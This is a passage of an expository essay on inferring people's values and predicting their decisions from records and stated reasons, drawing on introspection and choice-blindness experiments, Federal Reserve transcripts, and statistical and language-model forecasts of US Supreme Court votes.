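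The record can rule out a decision if it shows how well the treatments work for enough of the patients. Among the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, treatment 1 helped everyone and treatment 0 helped half. At worst, treatment 1 helps none of the other patients once they take the second drug, and succeeds in 40% of all cases. At best, treatment 0 helps all of the other patients, and succeeds in 80% of all cases. The ranges overlap, so either choice remains possible. If 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90% of cases and treatment 0 in at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0, without knowing anything more about its beliefs.

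The guarantee depends on how much of the record resembles the new situation. It also depends on the AI being competent and on the observer knowing what the AI wants. Someone observing a court or ministry usually can't be certain of the institution's competence or its aims.

Economists often have to predict behaviour in situations with no precedent. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so the record can't directly show how people would respond to a much lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. The simulations suggested that lowering the tax on cars and raising the tax on petrol would increase revenue, reduce pollution and leave most people better off. This forecast required a model of how people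 choose as well as a count of past purchases, and the existing record can't fully test that model.

### Looking for cases that separate the explanations

For human decision-makers, the planner covers several different things. Suppose a member of a drug-approval committee votes against a drug that has serious side effects and a poorly run trial. The vote may reflect her values, if she gives great weight to side effects, or a belief that the trial was unreliable. She may also have misread the results, or be returning a favour to a colleague who opposed the drug. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of votes in three other cases, provided the colleague takes no side in the two that involve other drugs.

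| Reason for the first vote | Another drug: serious side effects, sound trial | Another drug: mild side effects, poor trial | The same drug again, with clearer results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values: side effects matter most | No | Yes | No |
| Belief: the trial was unreliable | Yes | No | No |
| Error: she misread the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy: she owed a colleague a vote | Yes | Yes | No |

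The three cases together separate all four explanations, though no single case does. The observer would learn much less from a hundred more drugs with serious side effects and poor trials. In practice she may have had several reasons at once, and each explanation only makes a vote more or less likely.

The most useful cases to look for are those in which the rival explanations predict different decisions, and these deserve the most attention. The one employment dispute in which the statute favoured the worker, for example, shifted the odds by a factor of nine. Weaker cases can add up, but slowly. If a vote has a probability of 0.6 under one explanation and 0.5 under the other, it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2, and it takes about twelve such votes in a row to match that one dispute.

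An observer who can choose the questions, such as a developer testing a language model, should follow Amin and Singh's method for choosing mazes, which selects the test whose least informative result would still rule out the most explanations. An observer of a court has to search past cases for such tests instead. It helps to write down what each explanation predicts before reading the outcome, because almost any explanation can be made to fit afterwards.

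Strategy is especially hard to isolate because it depends on what colleagues are doing. A member who votes with the chair on every close question may share the chair's views or may want the chair's support later. Secret ballots, votes after the chair has announced a retirement, and votes whose outcome is already certain all change the value of a favour without changing the merits of the question. For agents who respond to other players, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has the more modest aim of finding a reward function that produces roughly the same responses as the true one, even if the two differ. That would be enough to predict how the member reacts to this chair's moves, but perhaps not how she would vote once there is no chair whose support she wants.

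## How much stated reasons reveal

If the drug-approval committee member explains her vote, she might mention things that a list of votes would leave out, such as a doubt about how the trial recruited its patients. But she chooses what to say, and people with quite different values may give the same reason. A stated reason is evidence about someone's values only to the extent that a person with other values would have been less likely to give it.

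Take the judge who ruled for the employer in five cases where the statute favoured the employer. Suppose that judges who follow the text cite it in 95% of their opinions, while judges who favour employers cite it in 80%, because it gives them a respectable ground for the result they want. An observer who starts at even odds and reads one opinion citing the text should raise the probability of the text hypothesis only to

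0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

An opinion that ignored the text would be much more informative. It has a probability of 5% under the text hypothesis and 20% under the employer hypothesis, so it would lower the probability of the text hypothesis from 50% to 20%.

Each citation multiplies the odds that the judge follows the text by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Five independent citations would multiply them by 2.4 and bring the probability to 70%. But judges don't make a new decision in each opinion about whether to cite the statute. Suppose that 95% of text-followers and 80% of employer-favourers cite it every time, out of habit, and the rest never do. The first citation then shows that the judge has the habit, the next four add nothing, and the probability stays at 54%. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, but five citations from one judge are closer to one observation than to five.

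These percentages are invented, and an observer of a real court seldom has good estimates of them. But research on people's explanations shows that a stated reason can be uninformative because people sometimes don't know what influenced them, or know but would rather not say.

### People who misread their own choices

A psychologist who controls what influences a choice can check whether people's explanations mention it. (Researchers test language models' explanations in a similar way.) *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports several such experiments. In one, the researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked about it directly, almost everyone denied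 that it had mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled how often students gave the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some answers, many more students said they had been influenced than could have been.

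Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what causes such choices. They had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, with or without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same. If people give the explanation an outsider would have guessed, it may show only what their culture considers a plausible reason. Two judges with different values but the same legal training might then sincerely give identical explanations.

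The experiments don't show how often explanations fail in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added, though, that their own guesses about what would influence people were usually wrong too. They also accepted that people explain themselves accurately when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised their review of earlier research as selective and argued that cues about what the experimenters expected could account for their results. It also disputed that participants must lack insight if their answers resemble those of outsiders. Someone who correctly remembers choosing a flat for its low rent will give the same reason as an outsider who guesses that the rent mattered.

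### Defending choices they did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, and offered their own experiments as a way to continue it. In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

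When the face people had chosen was swapped for one they had turned down, they noticed at once in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised this to 26% at most. In the other cases, people accepted the substituted face and usually explained why they had chosen it. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Some people mentioned features that only the substituted face had, while others described the face they had originally picked. Raters compared these explanations with those for genuine choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. An observer who trusted the more specific and confident explanations would therefore have trusted the false ones just as often.

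Later experiments reproduced the effect, but detection rates varied widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time in a computerised version. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which used eyewitness-style identifications, people noticed 18.9% of swaps at the time but 60.9% at some point. The large gap between the last two figures could mean that people notice swaps and keep quiet. Johansson had earlier told the British Psychological Society that his interviews with participants afterwards ruled this out.

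Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, challenged that answer. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and secretly swapped some of their choices. People reported 56% of the swaps during the experiment. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which photographs had been wrong, the total share identified, either during the experiment or afterwards, rose to 92%, with few false alarms. Ten participants who had said nothing during the experiment later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

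People's pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. This suggests the swaps had registered, though it doesn't prove people could have described them. The results were weaker in a second experiment with faces, where people identified 72% of swaps at one time or the other and were less accurate afterwards. Choice blindness may therefore occur with similar faces, but much less often than the original 13% detection rate implied.

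Even if the criticism is right, someone weighing explanations can still be misled by them. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures they hadn't chosen. Grassi and colleagues argue that these people knew their own choices but thought their task was to explain whatever picture appeared. A junior official who has to defend a minister's decision is in a similar position, and may do it just as fluently.

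### What people do know about their choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people understand their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine listed features, such as the size of a home or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

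About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's 100 choices and work out the weights. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that even accurate reports come from theories anyone could apply. The participants apparently knew something about their choices that an outsider with the same record missed. But this doesn't show that asking people works better than a statistical analysis of the record, because Morris and colleagues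 used such an analysis to decide which answers were right.

The features in these studies were on the screen and were sensible reasons for choosing a home, while the position of a pair of stockings is not prominent or a sensible reason for choosing them. An observer should therefore trust a stated reason that names an obvious consideration more than a denial that an embarrassing or trivial one played a part. For example, a judge may well know that a statute's wording influenced a ruling but be wrong about whether the worker's accent did.

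### Describing preferences or showing them

People can also know what they want but describe it badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose lotteries for them, and they could consult their earlier choices as they wrote. Their bonus could depend on the model's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the model.

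Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 only a participant's first 13 choices, and another copy only the written instructions. They also tested the model with other information.

| What the model had about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
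| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 65% is in effect a base rate, showing how well the model did by knowing how people in general choose. Written instructions added six percentage points and past choices added nine. The three-point difference is small but statistically reliable, and Ellis and Huang found similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

As few as two choices could match the written instructions, if the choices were difficult or of a kind where people often depart from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were not enough, because one lottery in each easy pair was clearly better, so people with very different tastes for risk would usually choose the same one. The judge's citations have the same weakness.

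The AI-written descriptions show that words could have conveyed nearly everything in the choices, but people's own instructions were much shorter, averaging 239 characters to the AI's 1,546. People's choices gave better predictions than their instructions for 46% of them, worse predictions for 28%, and equally good ones for the rest. People also did not know how well they had described themselves. When Ellis and Huang asked which source the model should use, 56% of those for whom the source made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably more than half.

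The instructions predicted worst for people whose choices were hardest to summarise. For example, someone might choose a certain payment over an 80% chance of a larger one, then prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so under standard theory the preference shouldn't change. Among people who showed no such reversals, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others had more to explain, such as how much weight they gave to probabilities of different sizes.

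Morris and colleagues had participants rate a list of features, while participants in this study had to decide for themselves what to mention. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the comparison is a reason to ask a decision-maker about specific factors, not just "Why did you decide that?"

### What central bankers said in private

Unlike these participants, members of official committees often have strong reason to hide what they want. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets the main US interest rate through its Federal Open Market Committee. The committee meets in private, but the Federal Reserve publishes transcripts years later, so researchers can compare what members argued with how they voted.

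*The FOMC* (Meade 2005) compared what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said with how they voted at meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Voting members voiced disagreement with his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. The vote also covered a signal about which way rates might move next, and voting members disagreed with his proposed signal 19.1% of the time. (The original article gave 28% for disagreement over the rate, but Meade later corrected that figure.) Members without a vote at the meeting disagreed with the proposed rate more often, 19.3% of the time.

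Meade suggests that members dissented only when their disagreement passed some threshold. They may have thought that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support a chairman who had to defend the policy before Congress. If so, a dissent is good evidence of strong disagreement, but a member who voted with the chairman may also have disagreed, though not strongly enough to do so publicly. A scale built from the votes would place some members closer to Greenspan than they were. Meade points to an even larger gap at the Supreme Court in the late nineteenth century, where Lee Epstein, Segal and Spaeth found a dissent rate of 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their published decisions.

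People also speak differently in private discussions when they expect others to read the transcript. According to a Cato Institute article on natural language processing, a 2008 study by Meade and David Stasavage found that the decision to disclose the committee's transcripts reduced dissent and led members to rely more on prepared remarks. Transcripts from before members expected publication are therefore better evidence of what they thought than later ones, though the later ones look just as complete.

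Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, used the tone of the discussions to estimate the inflation rate the committee wanted. Economists had usually tried to infer that rate from interest-rate decisions, but doing so requires knowing how the committee thinks interest rates affect the economy. This is the problem of separating goals from planning that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Shapiro and Wilson avoided it by assuming that members speak more negatively when conditions are further from what they want.

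Let π be the committee's inflation forecast and π* the rate it wants. If negative language rises with the square of the gap between them, then, leaving aside other conditions,

negativity = a(π − π*)² = aπ² − 2aπ*π + a constant

A statistical analysis of past meetings estimates the coefficients on π² and π. Dividing the second by −2 times the first gives π*, the desired inflation rate. For example, estimates of 2 and −6 would give −6 / (−2 × 2), or 1.5%.

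The estimate of the committee's inflation goal for 2000 to 2011 was also about 1.5%. Outsiders had generally assumed 2%, partly because inflation was usually close to that. An observer who assumed the committee was meeting its goal would therefore have misread it. The transcripts offer some direct support for the lower figure. In September 2006 Ben Bernanke, then the chairman, joked about the "de facto inflation targeters" the members had become, with their 1.5% goal. Shapiro and Wilson also separated members who had said they preferred 1.5% from those who had said they preferred 2%, and the tone of each group's remarks gave an estimate close to its stated figure.

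Even this unusually rich record leaves some values uncertain. The committee's language became more negative when the stock market fell or growth slowed, and responded less to the economy's current spare capacity. Members may have cared about growth and share prices for their own sake, or used them to predict unemployment. Shapiro and Wilson found some evidence that growth mattered in itself, but don't claim to have settled the question.

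The committee announced an official target of 2% in January 2012, and the tone of its minutes after that also implies a target of about 2%. Shapiro and Wilson think the inflation rate members preferred had probably been rising before the announcement. But a public target also gives members a new reason to describe 2% inflation as a success, whatever rate they privately prefer.

### Reasons that are harder to fake

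A reason is more informative when someone with other values would have more to lose by giving it. Suppose the judge rules for an employer but adds that the statute would have protected the worker if the dismissal had come a month later. Workers' lawyers will quote that remark in other cases, which a judge who favours employers would want to avoid. If judges who follow the text include such remarks in 20% of opinions and judges who favour employers do so in 4%, one remark multiplies the odds that the judge follows the text by five. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would now be 83% confident that the judge follows the text. A drawback that is the same for everyone doesn't make a reason more informative. A very long opinion takes effort whatever the judge's values, so its length is weak evidence of them.

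An observer can also learn more from reasons people give before they know which result they will have to justify. Suppose the committee member says, before seeing the trial results, that she would accept serious side effects in up to 2% of patients. If the rate turns out to be 1% and she still votes against the drug on safety grounds, the observer has good reason to look for another explanation. If she had named her limit only after seeing the results, she could have said 0.5%. Forecasters use justices' questions at oral argument, which come before the Court's decision. But the timing helps only if the speaker can't already guess which side the reason will favour, and a judge who announces a legal test after reading both sides' briefs probably can.

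### Opinions as commitments

Other reasons matter because they limit what the speaker can comfortably do next. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A judge who says a worker loses because she filed her claim late implies that other late claimants should lose too, including some the judge might prefer to help. Antonin Scalia similarly wrote in 1989, from his own experience as a justice, that adopting a general rule in a majority opinion bound him as well as the lower courts, because he could not easily abandon it when he wanted a different result in a later case.

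The best reason to take judicial opinions seriously, even if they may not describe how judges reach their decisions, is that they constrain later ones. Lawyers will quote an opinion back to the judge, and lower courts will apply it to cases the judge never considered. A judge who later departs from it has to explain how the new case differs or admit to a change of mind. These pressures apply whether or not the judge believed the original reason.

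It is less clear how strongly judges' stated reasons constrain their later votes. Judges can often find some difference between two cases, and a majority opinion may contain compromises that its author would be glad to drop. The dissenters whom Segal and Spaeth studied had never endorsed the reasoning they kept voting against, so their votes provide little evidence about whether justices follow rules they wrote themselves. A better test would use cases in which a judge's own earlier reasoning supports the side the judge usually rules against.

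An opinion can therefore be a better guide to a judge's future rulings than to the judge's values. Suppose a judge rules for an employer and writes a general rule that courts must apply the statute's definition of "employee" exactly as written, whoever benefits. Suppose also that judges who follow the text would write such a rule in 60% of these cases, while judges who favour employers would do so in 20% and otherwise confine the ruling to its facts. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 75% confident that the judge follows the text.

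In the next case, the definition favours the worker. On the original assumptions, a text-follower rules for the worker with probability 0.9 and an employer-favourer with probability 0.1, so the forecast is a 70% chance that the worker wins. Now suppose that having published the rule raises the employer-favourer's figure to 0.6. The forecast becomes

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 83%

If the judge does rule for the worker, the observer learns less about the judge's values than if the published rule had put no pressure on the judge, because a judge who favours employers would probably have ruled the same way to avoid contradicting the earlier opinion. The ruling raises the probability of the text hypothesis from 75% to only 82%. Without that pressure, it would have raised the probability to 96%.

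## Forecasting the US Supreme Court with models, experts, crowds and language models

In one of the best-known attempts to forecast the Supreme Court, four researchers posted two sets of predictions online before the Court heard argument in each case of its October 2002 term (OT2002). One set came from a statistical model that used six simple facts about each case, and the other from legal experts who could use any information they liked. The model was better at predicting which side would win, even though it ignored published opinions, which may constrain a judge's later votes.

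### Six facts against 83 experts

The same nine justices had sat together since 1994 and had decided 628 cases. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe how they used those cases to build classification trees. A classification tree is a series of questions about a case that ends in a prediction, and each justice had their own. The questions could concern only six things:

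- which circuit the case came from
- its subject
- what kind of party was asking for review, such as an employer or the federal government
- what kind of party was on the other side
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the party asking for review argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

For cases that the model predicted would divide the Court, the decision tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor first tested whether the lower court's decision was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. If it was conservative, the prediction depended on further questions.

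*Grutter v. Bollinger* concerned a law school that considered race in admissions. The lower court had allowed this, which counted as a liberal decision, so the tree predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse. She voted to affirm. *Gratz v. Bollinger* concerned undergraduate admissions at the same university and matched *Grutter* on all six characteristics, so the tree again predicted a vote to reverse, this time correctly. The two admissions schemes worked differently, but the difference was not among the six characteristics, so no tree built from them could have predicted both votes correctly.

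The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They predicted cases in their own fields, and usually two or three of them worked separately on each case. They got 101 of their 171 case predictions right (59.1%), while the model got 51 of 68 cases right (75.0%). The experts did slightly better on individual votes, predicting 67.9% correctly compared with the model's 66.7%.

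The experts could predict more votes correctly than the model but fewer case outcomes, because some votes matter more to the outcome than others. Suppose the Court decides ten cases by five to four, and the same justice casts the deciding vote each time. One forecaster predicts the other eight justices perfectly but gets the deciding justice wrong in half the cases, and so gets 94% of the votes right but only 50% of the outcomes. A second forecaster always gets the deciding justice right but gets two other justices wrong in every case, one on each side, so the errors cancel out. This forecaster gets 78% of the votes right and all of the outcomes.

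Most observers considered O'Connor the decisive justice in the Court's 2002 term. The experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's, and much less accurately than the model did. They did best with the most liberal and most conservative justices.

The model's win is less certain than 75% against 59% suggests, because the 59% scores each expert separately and so ignores the benefit of combining their views. A majority of the experts on a case was right 40 times and wrong 21 times, and in seven cases the experts split evenly. If we count four of those seven as correct, in line with the experts' overall record, their combined score is 64.7%. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the remaining ten points would still appear about a quarter of the time. Even 64.7% is unimpressive for people with these credentials, though, since always guessing reversal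 would have been right in 63% of cases over the 35 terms up to about 2015.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the experts concentrated on a few leading cases, as lawyers learn to do, while the model gave all 628 cases equal weight. Large majorities of the experts also said that three of the model's six facts, the circuit and the identities of the two parties, had been unimportant to their predictions.

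The experts did much better in the eight cases about judicial power, which mostly raised narrow questions of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court had to decide whether a law that allowed suits in either state or federal court stopped a defendant from moving a case from one to the other. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm unanimously, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The answer probably depended on details of the statute that the model could not take into account. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), a longer account of the same contest, reports that the model did best in cases about economic activity.

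Martin and colleagues warn against treating the trees as explanations. For example, O'Connor tended to affirm conservative decisions from the Second Circuit, but they think this was probably a result of how the Court picked its cases. An observer could use the pattern to forecast her next vote, but would be wrong to conclude from it that she admired the Second Circuit.

### A forecast for every term since 1816

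The 2002 trees worked only while the same nine justices sat together. Katz and colleagues wanted a method that would keep working when the membership changed, so they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of past cases and considers a random selection of facts about them. One tree may learn a coincidence, such as a circuit's lucky run of affirmances, but other trees will learn different coincidences, and averaging reduces the effect of each.

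They began with 125 trees and added five each term, training only on cases from earlier terms. When a justice joined or left the Court, they grew a new forest. The inputs included each justice's past rate of voting to reverse and how far the lower court's decision was from that justice's usual political direction.

From 1816 to 2015, the forest correctly predicted 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes. Guessing the more common outcome of the previous ten terms scored 67.5% and 66.2%, so the forest's advantage was 2.7 percentage points on cases and 5.7 on votes. Over 28,000 cases, that advantage is very unlikely to be luck. The forest performed poorly in the early decades but beat the ten-term rule consistently after the Civil War. After John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, it did worse than both that rule and always guessing reversal.

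Stiglitz reran both older methods on the October 2024 term. The random forest correctly predicted 68% of votes and 75% of cases, and an adapted version of the 2002 trees correctly predicted 68% and 72%. Always guessing reversal would have been right for 65.5% of votes and 73% of cases, so twenty years of work had produced very little improvement on that base rate.

### How the answer gets into the test

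Leakage can also make a forecasting model look better than it is. Leakage means that the model's training or test includes information a real forecaster would not have had. This can easily happen by accident when the cases have already been decided.

Dividing cases into training and test sets at random can leak information about the test cases. Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen divided cases this way when they correctly predicted 74% of those from 2005 to 2015, so their model could learn from some of a term's decisions before predicting others from the same term. Stiglitz points out that cases in one term share influences, such as the public mood or relations among the justices. If the Court reverses unusually often one year, a model trained on half of that year's cases will learn this, but a forecaster at the start of the term in October cannot know it. It is safer to train on earlier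 terms and test on a later one.

The time the Court takes to decide a case can also reveal information about the outcome. Katz and colleagues included the number of days since oral argument because the fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous. They argued that a forecaster can update the prediction as the days pass. That is a fair defence for someone who can keep revising a forecast, but not for a lawyer who needs one the day after argument. When Stiglitz limited the forest to what was known at argument, its accuracy on OT2024 cases fell from 75% to 73%, a difference of one case. The lower score equals that of always guessing reversal.

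Even the subject assigned to a case can be a clue to how the Court decided it. The Court sometimes avoids a political question by deciding that a lower court had no power to hear the case. A researcher who labels the subject after reading the opinion will then call it a case about judicial power, though nobody could have been sure of that before the decision. Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the subject from the brief of the party asking for review.

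Language models add a further risk because their training text may include the decision or news about it. Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't guarantee that the outcome won't affect its forecast. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) therefore published its forecasts in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone location records, before the Court ruled. If it had published them after the ruling, readers could not have told whether a correct forecast came from the case materials or from the opinion.

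### A language model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz built his own model by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes from October Terms 2010 to 2023. He held back October Term 2024 to test it. For each case he collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. Other language models then turned these documents into a structured summary of the legal stakes, how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were and who interrupted whom.

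The model gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse in each case. Combining the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case requires an assumption about how much the justices' votes depend on one another. When each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of at least five such votes is 73% if they vote independently and 60% if they always vote the same way. Stiglitz estimated this dependence from earlier cases and then simulated each decision 10,000 times.

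The model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases. Its Brier score on votes was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for forecasting the term's overall reversal rate every time. The forecasts were well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points. The model's Brier score on cases was 0.16, compared with about 0.20 for a constant forecast.

The case score needs caution because there were only 56 cases. A rough 95% margin is

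1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) ≈ 0.10

This puts the model's long-run accuracy somewhere between 72% and 92% if later terms resemble this one, while always guessing reversal scored 73%. Stiglitz's figures imply that the two methods disagreed in nine cases. The model predicted that the Court would affirm in all nine, and it was right in seven. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The result is promising, but the model got only five more cases right than a rule that needs no knowledge of law.

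The model was right 83% of the time when it predicted reversal, but it correctly predicted only seven of the term's 15 affirmances. It missed five of the six unanimous ones and both of those decided by 5–4. Stiglitz thinks the model defaults to predicting reversal when the evidence in a case is weak, because the Court usually reverses. The 82% figure is therefore less reassuring for a party defending a favourable ruling than for one trying to overturn a ruling.

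Leakage is less of a worry here than in most tests of language models, because Meta released Llama 3.1 before OT2024 began. But the case summaries could still leak results. Stiglitz used "frontier" language models to extract the facts of each case, and any model trained on the OT2024 decisions could have included a hint of the result. His public forecasts for OT2025 are a cleaner test because he made them while the cases were pending.

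### Easy justices and difficult ones

If justices vote by ideology, the most liberal and most conservative justices should be the easiest to predict. In the Court's October 2024 term, this was true only of the most liberal justices.

| Justice | Votes predicted correctly in OT2024 |
|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% |
| Jackson | 86% |
| Roberts | 77% |
| Kavanaugh | 74% |
| Kagan | 71% |
| Barrett | 70% |
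| Gorsuch | 70% |
| Thomas | 70% |
| Alito | 67% |

Each figure is based on 53 to 57 votes, so most of the differences could be due to chance, though the gap between Sotomayor and Samuel Alito probably isn't. Alito and Clarence Thomas have the most conservative Martin–Quinn scores on the Court, yet the model predicted their votes less accurately than those of Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, who are closer to the middle.

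*Thompson v. United States* suggests a reason. The defendant, convicted under a law against false statements, argued that his statement was misleading but not false. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz thinks the model had learned that they are usually sceptical of criminal defendants, while in this case their commitment to the literal text mattered more. If so, *Thompson*, like the sixth employment case, distinguished between two explanations that may have fitted most of their earlier votes equally well. But this is Stiglitz's interpretation of two wrong predictions, and he could not observe what the model had learned.

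The model's accuracy also varied with the time of year. It correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. The Court tends to announce its most controversial decisions in June, at the end of the term, and Stiglitz's explanation is that these often divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. The model did better on 6–3 decisions (eight out of nine) than on 7–2 decisions (six out of ten).

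Criminal procedure was the hardest subject, with six of ten cases predicted correctly. Stiglitz considers whether this shows that judges have more discretion there, but also offers another explanation. A defendant facing prison has reason to pursue a doubtful argument that a company would drop, so more of these cases may depend on small ambiguities in the law.

### What justices give away in oral argument

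Forecasters have long treated the justices' questions as clues to how a case will be decided. Roberts studied 28 cases around the time he joined the Court and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. This doesn't show how much the questions add to what a forecaster already knew. If the side with the weaker case attracts more questions, someone who had read the briefs might have picked the same losers.

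Stiglitz tested this by training a second version of his model without any information from oral argument. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% of votes and from 82% to 71% of cases, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing reversal. At least in this one term, then, the briefs and the lower court's decision alone did not help the model predict the winner better than the base rate. The questions at oral argument helped it identify cases the Court would affirm. It found seven of the 15 affirmances with them and only three without.

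Adding oral argument raised accuracy by ten percentage points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, and modestly for Roberts and Elena Kagan. For Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito, it made almost no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Ten points is only five or six votes for any one justice, so the order within these groups means little.

Gorsuch's result has some independent support. Without oral argument, the model predicted only about 55% of his votes, which suggests that his positions were hard to infer from the type of case. Brady Kelly, who won a popular Supreme Court prediction game two years in a row, recorded his forecasts before and after argument in the October 2023 term. He reports that Gorsuch was the justice he predicted worst before argument and best afterwards (*Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*,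 a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors).

Human listeners may also notice things that the model misses. Kirill Muzyka, the winner for OT2024, explained his method in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*. He pays most attention to friendly questions, which help a lawyer make a point. Justices ask both sides hard questions, so a hard question is weak evidence of how they will vote, but they seldom help the side they will vote against. Muzyka found Sotomayor, Jackson and Alito the easiest to read. Using the justices' questions improved the model's predictions a lot for Sotomayor and Jackson, but almost not at all for Alito. Stiglitz's test measures how much his model could extract from a transcript, which may be less than the transcript contains.

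None of this shows whether oral argument changes justices' minds, because questions would reveal the vote of a justice who had already decided just as well as the vote of one who was still thinking. Muzyka suspects both happen. He thinks the justices often come to technical statutory cases without firm views but have usually made up their minds in ideological cases.

Observers can also misread the justices' questions, as the *Chatrie* case shows. Police investigating a bank robbery used a warrant to get location records from Google for phones near the bank. The records helped to convict Okello Chatrie, who argued that this violated his constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. After the oral argument, according to Feldman, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police keep using such warrants. In 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's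 records was a search, a ruling that one later account called "somewhat surprising".

The three legal AI tools in the National Law Review test had the same transcript and the briefs, and all of them predicted that the Court would reverse. Two forecast a 5–4 vote and the third 7–2. The 6–3 ruling on whether there was a search fits the direction of these forecasts, but it doesn't show that the Court reversed the lower court's judgment. A court can find that police carried out a search and still uphold a conviction because the officer relied on the warrant in good faith. Several judges in the court below had taken that position or something close to it, and 15 of the 16 judges who considered whether to exclude the evidence had declined to do so.

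Feldman picked *Chatrie* as an example of a misleading oral argument, so it doesn't show how often oral arguments mislead. He contrasts it with *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case in which the justices' questions correctly suggested the direction of the ruling, and *Trump v. Barbara*, a birthright citizenship case in which the questions suggested who would win more clearly than how the justices would split.

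### Thousands of amateurs

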